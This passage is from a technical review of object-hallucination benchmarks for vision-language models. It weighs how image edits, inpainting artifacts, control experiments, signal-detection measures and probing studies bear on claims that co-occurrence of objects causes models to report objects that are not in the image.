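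Six of the nine models missed fewer inserted objects than original context objects. One would expect the opposite if unlikely objects were harder to recognize, but the comparison isn't fair, because Gemini chose replacements that would be easy to draw and people removed the failed edits, while context objects in COCO can be tiny, half hidden or wrongly labelled. InternVL2.5 is the clearest exception. It missed 29.3% of the inserted objects but only 11.1% of the context objects, so a general reluctance to answer yes can't explain its trouble with inserted objects.

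The edits also do less than the causal graph implies. They change only the image, although Xu and colleagues write that the intervention breaks spurious correlations. A trained model's answer depends on the image and the question, or Y = f(X, Q). Co-occurrence in the training data helped shape f, and f stays the same throughout the test. If the model has learned to associate keyboards with mice, replacing a keyboard with a pizza removes the cue from that image, but the association can still affect the model's answer about the next photograph of a desk.

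For a fixed model, do(X = x_cf) therefore just means supplying a different image. CAC and AAC are ordinary before-and-after comparisons, like BEAF's, and they measure the effect of everything the edit changed. They are useful for that, but the notation doesn't separate the effect of co-occurrence from the effects of the other changes.

Xu and colleagues also asked seven of the models for brief descriptions and scored them with CHAIR. Qwen2.5-VL mentioned an absent object in 54.7% of its descriptions of edited images and 44.1% of its descriptions overall, which implies about 25% for the original photographs. The same calculation gives a rise of 20 to 30 points from original to edited images for every model. Some of these absent objects could be things that usually appear with the inserted object, such as a fork with a pizza, which the polling questions don't cover. But CHAIR normally also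 counts an object as present if people named it in their captions, and the edited images had none. If the scoring relied on object labels alone, some of the objects counted as absent may have been in the images.

### Replacing an object with a similar one

*Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (Li, Juvekar and colleagues, 2025) presents HalluSegBench, which applies replacement to segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels of the object that a phrase describes. The benchmark has 3,673 pairs of images covering 816 types of object. The replacements were chosen to resemble the originals, such as a giraffe for an elephant or a teapot for a bowl. Each pair allows four tests. In the original photograph, a model should mark the elephant when asked for an elephant and mark nothing when asked for a giraffe. In the edited one, it should do the reverse.

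A false mask shows where the model located the absent object, which a false yes does not. The Confusion Mask Score uses this information:

CMS = (α|C| + |N|) / (α|M|)

M is the area of the object in the image, C is the area of the false mask that overlaps that object, and N is the area of the false mask outside it. The constant α is greater than 1, so confusing two objects raises the score more than marking background does. For example, if α is 2 and a false "elephant" mask covers 60 of a giraffe's 100 pixels and 20 pixels elsewhere, the score is (2 × 60 + 20) / (2 × 100), or 0.7. An empty mask gets the ideal score of 0.

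The model LISA-7B scored 0.31 when asked for the replacement in the original image and 0.73 when asked for the original object in the edited image. On questions like these, which describe an object directly, eight of the nine models did worse on the edited image. Li, Juvekar and colleagues infer that models rely on context more than on what they see. But the surroundings are the same in both images, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. The generated giraffe may have kept something of the elephant's shape. The replacements also resemble the originals by design, so confusion between similar objects probably caused many of the false masks.

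The researchers trained their own model, RobustSeg, on all four combinations of image and phrase. It scored 0.11 on the original images, compared with 0.20 for the best earlier model, but 0.40 on the edited ones, compared with 0.43. This training therefore helped much more when the phrase named the wrong object than when the object in the image had changed.

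## Whether an edited image is a fair test

Traces of an erased object, such as the elephant's shape in HalluSegBench, could affect a model's answer about any edited photograph. A hallucination test is fair only if the edit removes all evidence of the target object, leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, and adds nothing that affects the answer.

A faulty edit can make the test overstate or understate hallucination. Suppose a keyboard is erased from a photo of a desk that also has a mouse on it, and the model is asked whether the photo shows a keyboard. If the keyboard's shadow is still on the desk, "yes" may be a sensible inference, and counting it as a hallucination would overstate the problem. If the edit also smudges the mouse, it removes a cue that could have misled the model, so the test will understate hallucination.

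### Traces of the missing object

Shadows, reflections and changes in lighting often remain after the object that caused them is removed, as *BeyondMasks* (2026) found for video. Some traces are stronger evidence of an object than others. A cat's tail sticking out from behind a sofa means a cat is there, so "yes" is the right answer, and BEAF repaired such images by hand. A shadow shows that something is blocking the light, though it could be outside the frame. A hand curled around a missing cup is weaker evidence still, because it could have been holding a phone. It is also harder to deal with, because the hand was in the original photograph and remains even if an editor erases every pixel of the cup.

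Huang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Interaction-Consistent Object Removal via MLLM-Based Reasoning*, propose erasing the target along with everything that no longer makes sense without it. They list four kinds of associated element:

- effects of lighting, such as shadows and reflections
- things physically connected to the target, such as the leash of a dog
- things the target produced, such as footprints in sand
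- things that lose their purpose without the target, such as the sign above a fire extinguisher

In one object-removal method, GPT-4o lists the elements that would look wrong once the target object is gone. A segmentation program outlines them, and a removal model erases them all. GPT-4o then compares the result with a description of the expected picture, and a second removal model erases anything left over. On 110 test cases, the method's results had an average similarity of 0.937 to the correct picture, compared with 0.873 for Nano Banana, the best of the four general editors tested.

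This thoroughness is a problem for a hallucination test. In one example, the method erases a bicycle along with its rider, since a bicycle can't travel down the road by itself. But the bicycle is the context object that might lead a model to report a person, so without it the image no longer tests for that hallucination. Keeping the bicycle also makes the test unfair, because a bicycle balancing upright in the road is good evidence of a rider.

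The dilemma is milder for objects that appear together without touching. A monitor makes a keyboard likely, but a desk with a monitor and no keyboard still looks ordinary. Testers can avoid much of the problem by erasing only objects that nothing else in the picture holds, wears or rests on, but they then lose some of the strongest co-occurrences, such as skis and the person standing on them.

### Changes elsewhere in the photograph

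Ordinary inpainting changes only the masked area, but editors that follow written instructions often regenerate the whole picture, which makes unwanted changes more likely. In Huang and colleagues' comparisons, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 changed the look of a floor and walls while removing a person, and moved boxes onto the floor in another picture. Their own method erased an ornament from a sofa because the description of the expected picture omitted it. In a hallucination test, the ornament might have been a context object.

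*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses two filters against such changes. The study removes objects to test whether models' written reasoning mentions the things that affect their answers. It rejects an edit if more than 20% of the pixels changed, or if less than half of the changed area lies on the object meant to be removed. These filters, along with a check that there was a removable object, kept 35.5% of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from another.

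The second filter is fairly loose. If the erased object covered 5% of the picture, another 5% could change elsewhere, which is more than enough for a computer mouse to disappear.

Even with a perfect mask, the editor has to invent whatever the removed object was hiding. If a keyboard covered half a notebook, the editor may complete the notebook or leave a fragment that looks like something else.

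### Marks that the editing adds

Inpainting can also add unwanted objects, as *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* describes. Pasted objects, such as those in AutoHallusion, can have hard edges and the wrong lighting.

Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, measured how much such errors affect captions. They took 4,000 photographs from Flickr, blanked out or degraded the centre of each, and had three versions of Stable Diffusion restore it. Three captioning models then described the original and restored pictures. The researchers scored each caption by how close its meaning was to human-written captions of the original. This table shows the change in that score when the centre was completely blank before inpainting.

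| Inpainting model | BLIP | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −2.8% | −4.1% | −4.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | −0.6% | −2.8% | −3.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | −17.9% | −24.6% | −29.5% |

Stable Diffusion 3, the newest inpainting model, lowered the scores by far the most. This may be because the researchers ran it at a lower strength than the other two models, after higher strengths either overwrote much of the picture or left the blanked centre empty. When they blurred the centre instead of blanking it, Stable Diffusion 3 lowered the scores by only 2.4% to 6.7%.

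Across the nine combinations of inpainting model and type of damage, BLIP's captions tended to be worse when the pixel error was larger, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.95. Nine points is a small sample, and the blank-centre result for Stable Diffusion 3 is far from the rest, but the correlation stayed negative when any one combination was left out.

These drops are not all errors by the captioning models. In one picture, the inpainting turned a man in a blue shirt into what the model captioned as a woman. If the new picture does look like a woman, the caption is right and counts as wrong only because it is compared with the old picture. The task also differs from object removal, because the inpainting models received the original captions and were meant to restore what had been there. The researchers also did not test yes-or-no questions. Still, the choice of inpainting model made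 a large difference, so a benchmark built with a single editing model may partly measure how that model alters images.

### When yes is a reasonable answer

Some edits remove an object without making its absence clear. A black patch, like those in the POPEv2 benchmark, could be hiding a keyboard, so it is fairer to ask whether a keyboard is visible than whether one is in the image. If the edit seamlessly replaces the keyboard with bare desktop, both questions have a clear answer, but if the replacement is blurry, the keyboard's absence may still be ambiguous.

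How often a model reports an erased object also depends on how the question is asked. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) used LaMa to erase objects from COCO photographs, then tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 13B and InternVL3.5-8B. When asked "Is there a…", the models reported the erased object in 56% to 70% of cases. When asked to list all objects in the image from a fixed set of categories, they included it in 27% to 45% of cases.

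Both formats used the same pictures, so traces left by editing can't explain the difference by themselves. A bias toward answering yes may explain part of it, since that bias can affect only the yes-or-no questions. But a model asked for a list can leave out objects that it would report if asked about them directly. In the unedited photographs, these models listed the target only 58% to 83% of the time.

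### Checking the edits

The most direct check is to have people look at the edited images. In *Counterfactual Tests*, three annotators judged 60 image pairs that had passed the automatic filters. They found that the editor had correctly removed the object in 93.3% of judgments, and that the question still made sense in 86.1%.

An error rate of that size matters more for models with lower hallucination scores. If 7% of the images in a removal test still contained the target, a perfect model would appear to hallucinate in 7% of them. That is a small part of LLaVA-1.5's 61% on BEAF but more than half of InternVL2's 12.6%. BEAF's own error rate should be lower because of its manual repairs.

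BEAF and MERLIM also used object detectors to check their edits. A detector can catch failed removals, but it misses some. Suppose 10 of 100 edits leave the object in place, and the detector finds 7 of those 10. Discarding those 7 leaves 93 images in which the detector doesn't find the object, but 3 of them still contain it.

Detectors are also poor at finding traces of a removed object. They learn to find objects, so they may miss a shadow or a curled hand, and they report nothing when their confidence is below a threshold. A vision-language model receives features from the whole picture and may respond to a faint outline that the detector doesn't report. A detector should at least find the object reliably in the original image before its failure to find it in the edited one is treated as good evidence of removal. OWLv2 did not meet this requirement in MissingBench-Verified.

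*ReMOVE* (Chandrasekar, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2024) points out that a CLIP score can't distinguish removal from replacement when there is no correct picture to compare against. For the keyboard question, replacing the object with a vase is harmless, but replacing it with a laptop is a problem.

They propose a score of their own, also called ReMOVE. The program averages a vision encoder's output for the patches inside the mask and for those outside it, then measures how similar the two averages are:

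ReMOVE = cos(mean inside the mask, mean outside the mask)

A high score means the filled area resembles its surroundings. When 20 people chose between pairs of edited pictures, the score matched their choice 74.7% of the time. The score works on small objects only if the program first crops the picture so that the mask fills about 30% to 50% of it. Without cropping, the score's correlation with an established quality measure on real photographs had the wrong sign.

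But averaging hides local faults. In *PROVE*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested ReMOVE and CFD, a score from *OmniPaint* (2025) that penalizes object-like shapes inside the filled area. They took good images, damaged the filled area, and counted how often each score preferred the undamaged version. Random guessing would give 50%. The last column shows their own score, RC-S.

| Damage | ReMOVE | CFD | RC-S |
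|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 60.1% | 49.3% | 100% |
| Original object pasted back over 30% of the area | 73.5% | 84.8% | 96.5% |
| Original object pasted back over 50% of the area | 89.2% | 93.0% | 99.7% |

The second row is the most worrying for hallucination tests. When nearly a third of the object remained, ReMOVE rated the picture with the remains as better in about a quarter of cases. CFD can also penalize a correct removal. In one example, removing a doll exposed the bicycle seat behind it. CFD counted the seat as an invented object and rated the result worse than the unedited picture.

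RC-S slides a small window over the picture and compares the full distributions of features inside and outside the mask, instead of comparing two averages. Its rankings of removal methods matched people's rankings better, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 across six datasets, against 0.26 for ReMOVE and 0.16 for CFD. On RORD, a set of still photographs, its correlation was only 0.31.

But RC-S by definition treats everything outside the mask as correct background, so it does not count a shadow left there as a fault. The score could also drop after a correct removal, for example if erasing a keyboard reveals a notebook behind it. RC-S measures whether the filled area blends in, which is only loosely related to whether the image still contains evidence of a keyboard.

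*EraseLoRA* (2025) acknowledges that standard measures can't verify that an object has been removed without a trace, and uses a GPT model as the judge instead. This is risky for checking a hallucination test, because if the judge also tends to report absent keyboards beside monitors, it will reject good edits in the scenes the test is meant to examine.

### Choosing objects that are easier to erase

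Another approach is to avoid difficult removals altogether. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PURGE, a method that trains models to stop relying on surroundings. To make its edited images, it erases a COCO object with LaMa only if the object meets these limits:

- Its outline covers between 1.5% and 20% of the image.
- Its bounding box, the smallest rectangle around it, has an overlap of at most 0.08 with the box of any other labelled object. The overlap is the shared area divided by the total area of the two boxes.
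- The image has at most 10 labelled objects.
- The object does not lie within 3.5% of the image's border.
- Its outline has a solidity of at least 0.40, which excludes very spindly or scattered shapes.

After inpainting, the program measures the average colour change in a ring around the mask's edge and discards the image if the change exceeds 45.

An object can pass the overlap limit even when its box lies entirely inside another object's box. Suppose a cup's box covers 2% of the picture and lies within a person's box that covers 50%. The overlap is 2 / 50, or 0.04, so the cup passes and the curled hand stays in the test. The ring measure would not detect the hand either, because it is designed to find visible seams. The limits also exclude tiny objects, very large ones and crowded scenes, so the results do not cover those cases.

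Schaumlöffel and colleagues use removal for the opposite purpose. To study how models locate objects, they needed pictures in which the object was necessary for the right answer. They started with 6,403 objects and kept those that a model identified in the original photograph but not after the object was removed. Only 2,248 passed for all three models.

This filter handles both context and leftover traces, either of which could lead a model to report an erased object. It does not measure how often context alone is enough to do so, because it also excludes objects that a model missed in the first place. The remaining pictures cannot provide an estimate of hallucination either, because the filter keeps only pictures that the models pass.

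### Controls that would settle the objections

The easiest control is a sham edit, which erases and refills a piece of background the same size as the object. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tried this on two models, and it shifted their answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), a study of how models read writing in images, filled random boxes that matched the text regions in number, size and shape. Filling these boxes had almost no effect on the models' ability to read. As a different control, *Counterfactual Tests* told the editor to preserve the picture, which shifted the answers less than removal did.

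These results are evidence against a large effect from editing in general. They don't rule out an effect from traces of a particular object, because a refilled patch of wall wouldn't be expected to look like a keyboard. A researcher could test for such traces by cutting a keyboard-shaped hole in a photograph of a desk that never had a keyboard, filling it in, and checking whether yes answers become more common.

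Mohammad and Younis also use a second question as a control. After erasing an object, they ask the model about it and about an unrelated object that is also absent, then subtract the error rate for the unrelated object from the rate for the erased one. If a model wrongly reports the erased keyboard in 60% of pictures and a giraffe in 8%, the difference is 52 percentage points. The subtraction removes most of the effect of general damage to the picture and of a bias toward answering yes, but a shadow left behind by the keyboard would still inflate the result.

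The paper's best evidence that the edits measure something real comes from unedited photographs. Across 18 models, this difference predicted which models would more often report likely but absent objects in ordinary COCO images, even after each model's tendency to answer yes was subtracted. Inpainting errors can't cause mistakes in unedited images. Weak visual recognition in some models could still raise both the difference and the rate of false reports.

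Having people answer the same questions would show which pictures are unfair tests. They should not know what the editor erased, and they should see edited and unedited pictures mixed together. The 2015 clip-art study came close, since new workers answered each question about the altered scene. In BEAF and ROHE, people inspected the edits instead, and someone who knows that the editor removed a keyboard may overlook a hint that would make a newcomer think it is still there.

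Using several editing methods would show whether a result depends on the method. *Where Vision Becomes Text* got similar results with LaMa, with a diffusion model and with simple blurring. The PURGE study offers a rougher comparison for hallucination. Before training, its model wrongly reported the target object in 61.2% of images with the object masked out, 64.8% of inpainted images, and 56.0% of images that had the object's typical surroundings but not the object. The last group was selected from unedited photographs, so most of the errors don't seem to depend on editing. But the three groups contain different pictures, and the study's models did unusually badly before training. Its Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.1% on the random version of POPE, while Lan and colleagues measured 97% for that model on POPE.

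The most convincing control is a pair of real photographs, taken before and after someone lifts the keyboard off the desk. The keyboard's shadow disappears too, and no program has to generate the desktop underneath. Such pairs are already used to train and test programs that remove objects from images. *ObjectDrop* (2024) trained a removal model on them, and *OmniEraser* (2025) assembled over 100,000 pairs from video frames. For *PROVE*, Li, You and colleagues filmed each scene twice from a tripod within two minutes, and kept 80 pairs after strict checks for changes in the background. Three quarters of those pairs remove people, so they would be of little use for testing keyboard hallucinations.

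BEAF and ROHE rely on inpainting alone. Merlo and colleagues come closest to a real-photograph control by using the VISIONS photographs of real rooms. A similar check on removal would not need many pictures. If 200 desks were each photographed with and without a keyboard, the margin of error on a false-yes rate near 60% would be about seven percentage points.

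## Whether co-occurrence causes the false reports

Suppose an edited photograph passes every check and a model still reports the erased keyboard. Researchers often conclude that the monitor and mouse misled it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The keyboard is absent from the image.
- The model answers that the keyboard is there.
- The monitor and mouse, which usually appear with keyboards, are in view.
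- Therefore, the monitor and mouse caused the model to answer yes.

A model can falsely report a keyboard in a photograph of a desk with a monitor and mouse even if co-occurrence didn't cause the error. It might answer yes to every question, or it might receive too little detail to tell a keyboard from a bare desktop and answer yes when unsure.

The conclusion often comes with a second causal claim, about training. Xu and colleagues, who built Causal-HalBench, propose that object hallucination comes mainly from models learning to associate objects that often appear together in training images. Changing the image can test whether the monitor affects the model's answer, but testing where the association came from requires changing the training data, or at least measuring it.

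### Varying the context objects

To find out whether the monitor and mouse cause the false reports, a tester has to compare pictures with and without them. A crossed design uses four versions of each photograph: one with the keyboard and the context objects, one with only the keyboard, one with only the context objects, and one with neither. This table uses invented numbers to show how often two models answer "yes".

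| What the picture shows | Correct answer | Model with a yes-bias | Model that relies on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, monitor and mouse | Yes | 95% | 95% |
| Monitor and mouse | No | 60% | 60% |
| Keyboard | Yes | 93% | 60% |
| None of the three | No | 55% | 10% |

The effect of context on false reports is the false-yes rate with the context objects minus the rate without them. This difference is 5 points for the model with a yes-bias (60 − 55) and 50 points for the model that relies on context (60 − 10).

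A test that removes only the keyboard uses just the top two rows, so it can't measure this effect. BEAF erased one type of object at a time, which leaves out the last row for any object that was in the original photograph.

The last row is also the hardest to produce. Erasing three objects leaves more traces than erasing one, and the extra damage could change the answer. A tester could balance this by making a sham edit to the picture that keeps the monitor and mouse, refilling two patches of wall or desktop the same size as those objects.

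### The crossed design in real photographs

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, filled all four cells by sorting photographs instead of editing them. For each target object, their program goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 lists objects and background elements that commonly appear with the target, such as a road for a fire hydrant. Further questions to GPT-4 weed out cues that are part of the target or easy to mistake for it.
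2. The detector OWLv2 scores every photograph for each cue.
3. For COCO, the program takes the 100 photographs with the highest scores for a cue and the 100 with the lowest. It does this separately for photographs with and without the target.
4. The model answers three wordings of the polling question for each photograph. The program keeps the cue that makes the largest difference to the yes rate.

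This table shows the average yes rates on COCO.

| Model | Target and cue | Target, no cue | Cue, no target | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

The cue raised false reports by 6.5 points (Qwen3.5) to 19 points (LLaVA-1.6). A general bias toward answering yes can't explain this, because it would affect photographs without the cue just as much.

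The size of the effect is less certain. The program tries many cues and keeps the one with the largest gap, so part of each gap is due to chance. Hosseini and colleagues also ran a version without this selection, comparing photographs from the target's broad COCO category, such as kitchen items, with photographs from other categories. False reports were still three to five times as common in the related photographs, but the differences were only about 2 to 6.5 percentage points. Objects in the same category can also look alike, as forks and spoons do, so some of these false reports may come from mistaking one object for another.

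Missing labels are another problem. Hosseini and colleagues left out keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because COCO photographs often contain them without a label. Other objects probably go unlabelled too, though less often, and an unlabelled fire hydrant is more likely to be beside a road than in a bedroom. Some of the reports counted as false may therefore be correct.

Another experiment combined the sorting with removal. The researchers deleted the image patches covering the target before the vision encoder processed them, so the model received neither the object nor a black shape in its place. This table shows how often three models still reported the target in COCO photographs, and how often they answered yes for a completely black image.

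| Model | Target deleted, cue present | Target deleted, no cue | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.0% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.3% | 15.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 34.8% | 15.1% | 4.0% |

The cue accounts for 20 to 24 points, which is more than half of the false reports in the first column. The other 15 points or so could come from other parts of the scene. They could also come from the deletion, since the remaining patches keep their original positions and the gap between them may reveal the object's outline.

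These are the most direct measurements of context, but they still compare different photographs. A photograph with a road usually also has buildings, signs and parked cars, so the gap measures the effect of that whole kind of scene, not just the road.

### Separating bias from sensitivity

A yes-bias can also distort comparisons between models on removal tests. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, measures separately how well someone can distinguish two situations and how readily they answer yes. Moon and colleagues did not use it, but the yes rates they report for BEAF are enough to calculate both measures.

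The theory treats each picture as giving the model some amount of evidence for the object. The model answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The amount varies from picture to picture along a bell curve, and pictures with the object have a curve with a higher average but the same spread. With H as the yes rate before removal and F as the yes rate after it, the two quantities are:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

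Bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for a model that can't tell the pictures apart. Bias is the threshold's signed distance from the midpoint between the averages, and a negative value means the model is biased towards answering yes.

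LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for 93.9% of the objects before removal and 61.4% after. Since z(93.9%) is 1.55 and z(61.4%) is 0.29, its sensitivity is 1.26 and its bias is −0.92. The sensitivity and bias figures in this table were calculated for this report from BEAF's yes rates; Moon and colleagues did not publish them.

| Model | Paired score (True Understanding) | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
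| Shikra, 7B | 52.7% | 1.47 | −0.26 |
| InstructBLIP, 7B | 33.5% | 0.98 | −0.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 32.6% | 1.26 | −0.92 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, 7B | 24.6% | 1.25 | −1.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 24.3% | 1.21 | −1.19 |
| InstructBLIP, 13B | 11.1% | 0.67 | −1.36 |

Much of the gap in paired scores comes from differences in bias. Shikra scored more than twice as high as mPLUG-Owl2, but its sensitivity was only slightly higher. With its own sensitivity and Shikra's bias, mPLUG-Owl2 would have yes rates of about 81% and 36% and a paired score of about 46%, which would close roughly three quarters of the gap. The two LLaVA models are also about equally sensitive, so the larger one did worse mainly because it was more biased towards yes. InstructBLIP-13B differs from these models because it was also much worse at telling the pictures apart.

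These figures depend on the theory's assumptions. The curves may not be bell-shaped or have equal spreads, and a single threshold may not suit both horses and remote controls. Each sensitivity also has a sampling error of about 0.1. When yes rates are near 100%, a few wrong labels among the original photographs can shift z(H) noticeably.

A more important limit is that the "bias" in this calculation may not be a general tendency to say yes. Every BEAF picture of the desk with its keyboard erased still contains the monitor. If the monitor adds the same amount of evidence for a keyboard before and after the edit, the calculation counts its effect as bias. It therefore can't distinguish a model that says yes to everything from one that says yes to whatever suits the scene.

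The same formulas applied to the SpurLens rates suggest that context acts this way. Adding the cue moved the bias of all five models towards yes by 0.8 to 1.0, but lowered their sensitivity by only 0.1 to 0.5. For LLaVA-1.6, bias went from 0.55 to −0.46 and sensitivity from 2.75 to 2.49. These figures probably overstate the shift, because the program chose the most effective cue separately for photographs with and without the target. Still, if a test always leaves the context in view, a model that relies on context can look much like one with a yes-bias.

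### Weak perception

Poor vision is another rival explanation. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models on large objects in familiar pictures, which should be easy to see. Their benchmark, POPEv2, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in 2026, uses 500 photographs from COCO's training set, which many vision-language models learn from. In each photograph, the researchers put a black rectangle over an object that covered 5% to 25% of the picture, and people checked that no part of the object was visible. The model answers the same polling question about the original and the masked picture.

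The last two columns of this table again come from the signal-detection formulas and are not in the paper.

| Model | Yes on originals | No on masked images | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% | 1.66 | −0.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% | 51.0% | 1.61 | −0.78 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% | 1.88 | −0.52 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94.4% | 65.8% | 2.00 | −0.59 |
| InternVL2-4B | 89.4% | 64.4% | 1.62 | −0.44 |
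| InternVL2-26B | 87.0% | 65.2% | 1.52 | −0.37 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% | 2.77 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% | 2.54 | −0.50 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% | 1.97 | −0.62 |

Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that better vision helps more than a larger language model. LLaVA-NeXT, which processes images at higher resolution, was about 15 percentage points more accurate on masked images than LLaVA-1.5, while model size made almost no difference within either family. However, the two families differ in more than resolution. Adding a second vision encoder to LLaVA-1.5-13B raised its accuracy on masked images only from 51.0% to 52.8%, and the modified model recognised fewer of the objects in the original images.

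Qwen2-VL's accuracy on masked images fell as model size increased, from 94.2% for the 2B model to 64.2% for the 72B model. Between the 2B and 7B models, most of the change was in bias. The 72B model was also less sensitive, which is odd because it should be better at interpreting images. One possible reason is that a more capable model is better at inferring what the black rectangle hides, such as a laptop that a woman and a girl are looking at.

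A model trained on the original photographs may report a removed laptop because it remembers that particular picture, rather than because laptops are typical of such scenes. LLaVA-1.5 scored higher when the researchers built the same test from COCO's validation images, which it had not trained on. They attribute the difference to overfitting to patterns in the training data, which could include both memory of single pictures and knowledge of typical scenes.

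### What the model's internal states contain

Even if the vision encoder detects that an object is missing, that information might be lost before the model answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues looked for it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers, trained here on the numbers inside the model to predict whether an image contained a dog.

The researchers collected 7,000 ordinary photographs, half of them with dogs, and used most of them to train probes on several parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then tested the probes on 177 photographs in which a black rectangle covered the dog. Probes on the image features were right every time near the start of the language model and 94.92% of the time in its deeper layers. The model's own answers were right 80.79% of the time, which is 25 fewer photographs than the probes in the deeper layers.

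Li, Zhou and colleagues infer that the fault lies mainly in the output layer, which turns the last internal state into a probability for each word. The result does show that the model contained information about the missing dog in a form that a linear classifier could use, so the vision encoder probably registered the change.

It is weaker evidence about where the error arises:

- A probe can find information that the model itself never uses.
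- All 177 test pictures had the answer no. A black rectangle is unlike anything in ordinary photographs, so it may have pushed the features towards "no dog" without the probe detecting that the dog was missing.
- The probes averaged the internal states over many positions, but the output layer receives only the state at the last position. The information could have been lost on the way there.
- Dogs are an easy case. The same model was right on 81% of the masked dogs but on only 49% of POPEv2's masked objects as a whole.

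The *SpurLens* study used a similar method and reached a different conclusion. Hosseini and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features from Qwen2-VL's vision encoder, without the language model. The classifiers' recognition rate fell by about 8 points when the usual cues were missing, and the full model's fell by about 6. The researchers conclude that the encoder is already biased. But their classifiers were also trained on ordinary photographs, so they could have learned to use snow as a sign of skis even if the encoder represented the two separately. The experiment also measured missed objects rather than false reports.

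Li, Zhou and colleagues offer one piece of evidence about co-occurrence itself. They recorded the scores, or logits, that LLaVA's output layer gave to the names of absent objects while the model captioned a picture of a remote control, a bed and a person. "TV" and "laptop", which often appear with remote controls, got higher scores than objects that rarely do. We would expect this if co-occurrence causes false reports, but the result comes from a single caption. It also doesn't show that the higher scores originate in the output layer, because that layer multiplies the last internal state by fixed weights, and earlier layers may already have favoured a television.

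### Retraining the output layer

Li, Zhou and colleagues then changed only the output layer, using a method called Obliviate. A model captions images from its own training data, and a program picks out the passages that mention invented objects. Training makes those passages less likely while keeping correct text likely. The quantity to minimize is

L = −Σ log p(correct text) + α Σ log p(invented passages)

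where α sets the strength of the unlearning. Only about 2% of the model's parameters change.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on masked images rose from 49.0% to 84.2%. But the share of yes answers dropped, which implies that the model recognised only 82% of the objects in the original photographs, down from 95.4%. In signal-detection terms, sensitivity rose from 1.66 to 1.92, while bias went from −0.85 to almost zero. The shift in bias alone would have raised accuracy on masked images to about 81%, so it explains nearly all of the gain.

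A version trained on less data, with 2,000 captions containing invented objects and 8,000 ordinary examples, did better, getting 82.2% of the masked images right. Judging by its F1 score, it still recognised about 91% of the original objects, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.3. Since the earlier layers stayed the same, the improvement must come from information already in the last internal state. This supports the researchers' view of the output layer better than the probes do.

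Obliviate doesn't show that co-occurrence is why the information went unused, because it targets every invented object, whether or not the object suits the scene. A fairer test would make one copy of the model unlearn only passages about likely objects and another copy unlearn only passages about unlikely ones, then compare how often each copy reports likely objects that aren't in the image.

### Where the association comes from

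To study the claim about training, researchers compare the objects that models invent with counts of how often objects appear together. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave each caption a co-occurrence score. For every invented object i and every other object j in the caption, they added

|S(i) ∩ S(j)| / (|S(i)| + |S(j)|)

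where S(i) is the set of descriptions that mention object i, and the bars count its members. If 250 descriptions mention a keyboard, 200 mention a monitor and 160 mention both, an invented keyboard beside a monitor adds 160 / 450, or 0.36.

Captions with invented objects tended to have higher scores than captions without them. Taken literally, though, the formula gives zero to any caption without an invented object, which would guarantee this result. Even if those captions were scored by another rule, caption length could explain the result, because the score is a sum that grows with the number of objects mentioned, and longer captions have more chances to contain an error.

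Zhou, Cui and colleagues found two factors besides co-occurrence. Invented objects tended to be ones the model had given a low probability when it wrote them, and to come late in the caption. All three factors overlap, since an object near the end has more earlier objects to co-occur with.

They also proved that a simplified system with two objects is less likely to be wrong about the second object when it is trained on data in which the two appear together less often. The system adds its score for the first object to its score for the second, so the proof assumes a link between them. The proof shows how co-occurrence in training could cause false reports, but not that it does so in a real model.

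The model's own earlier words, rather than the image, may also prompt a false report. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) gives two figures, 20% and 16%, for the share of invented objects that were the ones most often seen in training alongside something the model had already mentioned. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because many objects appear with people more often than with anything else.

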